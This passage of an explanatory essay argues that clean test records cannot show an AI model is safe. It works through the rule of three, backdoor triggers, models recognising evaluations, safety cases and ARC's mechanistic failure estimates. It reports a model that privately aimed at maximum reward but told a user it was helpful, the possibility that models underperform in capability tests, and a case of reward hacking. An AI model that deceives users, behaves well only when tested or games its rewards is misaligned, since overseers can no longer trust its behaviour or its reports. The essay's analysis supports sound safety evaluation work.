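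The forecasts aren't yet good enough to rely on. On a test with equal numbers of good and bad outcomes, the system was right 69.7% of the time. Suppose it is right 70% of the time about both kinds, and that 220 of 1,000 training runs produce a failure, roughly the proportion in the test. It would catch 154 failures, miss 66 and raise 234 false alarms.

Another limitation is that Chen and colleagues measured failures with multiple-choice questions. Removing suspicious examples from a real training dataset usually improved the answers to these questions, but made little difference in an audit of longer conversations.

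Some of the regularities may also be less stable than they look. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned networks seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but this depended largely on a difference in response length. After the researchers equalised the lengths, they could repeatedly push the networks back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

### What a clean test record shows

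A forecaster that is right 70% of the time can help a developer choose which dataset to inspect first. Showing that a network is safe requires much more, because a network with millions of users may cause serious harm even if it fails very rarely.

Suppose a network fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that uses are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

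(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 0.0003, which allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true number may be much lower, but the trials can't show this. Lowering the bound to one failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean trials. If a developer retrains the network to fix a failure, the earlier trials were of a different network, so the count starts again unless there is some reason to think nothing else changed.

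*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) makes a similar argument about software such as aircraft controls. A typical target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need about 340 years.

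Engineers often add a backup, but this doesn't remove the problem. If two separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If the second program fails in even 1% of the hours when the first does, both will fail together once in a million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. A developer who uses one network to check another faces the same difficulty, especially if both learned from similar data.

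### Tests that differ from use

The rule of three assumes the trials are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. If they aren't, the bound applies only to situations like those tested.

Evans told Filan that the network trained on insecure code gave malicious answers much more often when the question looked like its training examples. A test with ordinary questions would therefore underestimate how often programmers would get malicious answers. His team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only if the prompt contained a particular trigger. Someone who didn't know the trigger could run a million coding tests and find nothing wrong.

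A network could also behave well because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave language models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This result does not show whether models that can tell the difference when asked also behave differently during tests.

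But Evans described to Qureshi an experiment at Anthropic in which a model did adjust its answer to its audience. The model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted as much reward as possible but that people wouldn't like this. It then told the user that it aimed to be helpful and harmless. Researchers could read the reasoning, so they weren't deceived. Evans thinks such reasoning is a useful warning sign in current models, though models don't always reveal their plans in it and may stop doing so.

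If a network behaves well whenever it recognises a test, passing those tests doesn't show whether it is safe, just as tests on intact boxes couldn't show whether their parts were in series or in parallel. Tests the network can't recognise might show whether it is safe, and so might evidence about what happens inside it.

### What developers' assurances rest on

According to Chen and colleagues, developers as of 2026 usually train a model, audit it for misbehaviour and apply further safety training if they find any. The reports developers publish with new models, known as *system cards*, consist largely of results from such audits. Chen and colleagues warn that repeated testing and correction can fit a model to the particular tests, or even teach it to hide its misbehaviour.

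Developers also measure dangerous abilities using *helpful-only* models, which are versions without the usual refusals. These should show what the network could do for someone who got round its safeguards. Evans told Qureshi that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to be somewhat misaligned, which the company hadn't intended. A misaligned model might not use its full abilities in the tests.

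A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues (2024) describe several arguments a developer could make, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, or that the system can be trusted not to cause harm even though it could.

For a weak system, behavioural tests can support the argument from inability reasonably well. If a model can't complete even the easier steps of a dangerous task when people train it and help it succeed, a few thousand more trials are unlikely to change the conclusion. The argument from trustworthiness is much harder to support with tests, because it covers situations the tests didn't include and failures too rare to appear in them.

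### Whether to trust what nobody understands

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks current understanding of deep networks is far too limited to rely on. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023), he wrote that knowledge of networks' internals precise enough to predict strange failures was "currently mostly absent in the field". The surprise over emergent misalignment two years later is consistent with his claim.

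He also argued that tests on a weaker or contained system can't show how it will behave once it has real power. Suppose Bob wants to be dictator of a country, and his neighbours first make him pretend dictator of their town to see what he does. Bob knows that the townspeople can still overpower him, so his restraint is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers would need a theory to connect a system's behaviour in tests to its behaviour with real power.

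Soares doesn't think a theory would be enough. Newton's mechanics passed an enormous number of tests and still gives wrong answers near the speed of light. The only warnings were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Since new theories of complicated systems often fail when people first apply them to unfamiliar conditions, he would prefer that humanity not build very powerful AI until it understands much more.

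One reader replied that people can trust complex systems without analysing them part by part, and that networks are sturdier than Soares thinks. If someone removes part of a network, later parts often compensate without retraining. The reader also compared current research to the Wright brothers' work. After finding the published wing data unreliable, the brothers built a wind tunnel, tested over 200 wing shapes and used the results to design a better glider. They had made more than a thousand glides by the end of 1902.

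The Wrights show how much engineers can achieve with careful measurements. But even if none of their roughly one thousand glides had gone wrong, the rule of three means that, at 95% confidence, they couldn't have ruled out an accident rate of about three in a thousand. Pioneers might accept that risk, but airline passengers wouldn't. Unlike a wing, a deep network may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

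The reader's own experience suggests that some knowledge of the mechanism is also useful. The reader trained a language model on a reward from a second model, which read each text and answered yes or no. A text containing "yes" made the second model more likely to answer "yes", so the first model learned to use the word more and more, until it wrote nothing else. Stopping the training early would have hidden the problem but left a network already partly shaped by the faulty reward. Understanding why the word spread allowed the reader to see this and look for better remedies.

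Evan Hubinger, who mentored the *Evidence Sets* author, proposed in 2023 that evaluators should examine how well developers understand their networks, as well as how the networks behave. The proposal doesn't prescribe how developers should gain that understanding. Evaluators could test that understanding by asking for predictions before training, as Chen and colleagues did. But Chen and colleagues' forecasting system did fairly well without any account of what the networks compute, so evaluators would have to ask about cases unlike past results.

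### Estimating failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, hopes to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure from the network's weights, even if no test has ever produced one. A single neuron shows why this might be possible. Suppose it has weights of 3 and 4, and counts as failing when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is above 25. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, the sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of

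√(3² + 4²) = 5

A failure therefore requires a value more than five standard deviations above the average, which happens about once in 3.5 million uses. The calculation gives this rate without any trials, while 10,000 random trials would have a 99.7% chance of producing no failures.

It also shows what happens when conditions change. If the standard deviation of each input rises by 10%, the threshold is only about 4.5 standard deviations above the average, and failures become almost ten times as common. The accuracy of this answer depends on how well the inputs are described, but a tester could not calculate it from the original clean record.

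*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains that ARC calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. Its example is estimating how many more whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors than an odd number. If someone checks 100 of them and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors and 40 have an odd number, an ordinary survey would suggest that even counts lead by 20 percentage points across the whole range. A mechanistic estimate starts by assuming that even and odd counts are equally common and that the result for one number reveals nothing about another. It therefore expects no lead among the unchecked numbers and estimates a total lead of only 20 in about a billion.

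The assumption about unexamined numbers could be wrong, and nobody has fully proved it. ARC accepts this, but expects that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure explains the failure and could improve the estimate.

For networks with several layers and random weights, ARC has a method that works out the distribution of the activations one layer at a time, starting from the distribution of the inputs. It estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs. Trained networks are harder because training adds structure to the weights. Finding that structure in the finished weights may be impossible in the worst case, since cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from reading its code than from running it. ARC therefore wants to record the structure as it forms during training.

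The plan also needs a realistic description of what users will ask and a precise definition of a catastrophe. ARC is willing to learn about users from samples because their questions, unlike a network's weights, haven't been shaped by training that might favour deceiving people. The researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of using a network's structure to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find a good simple example would be "a huge red flag".
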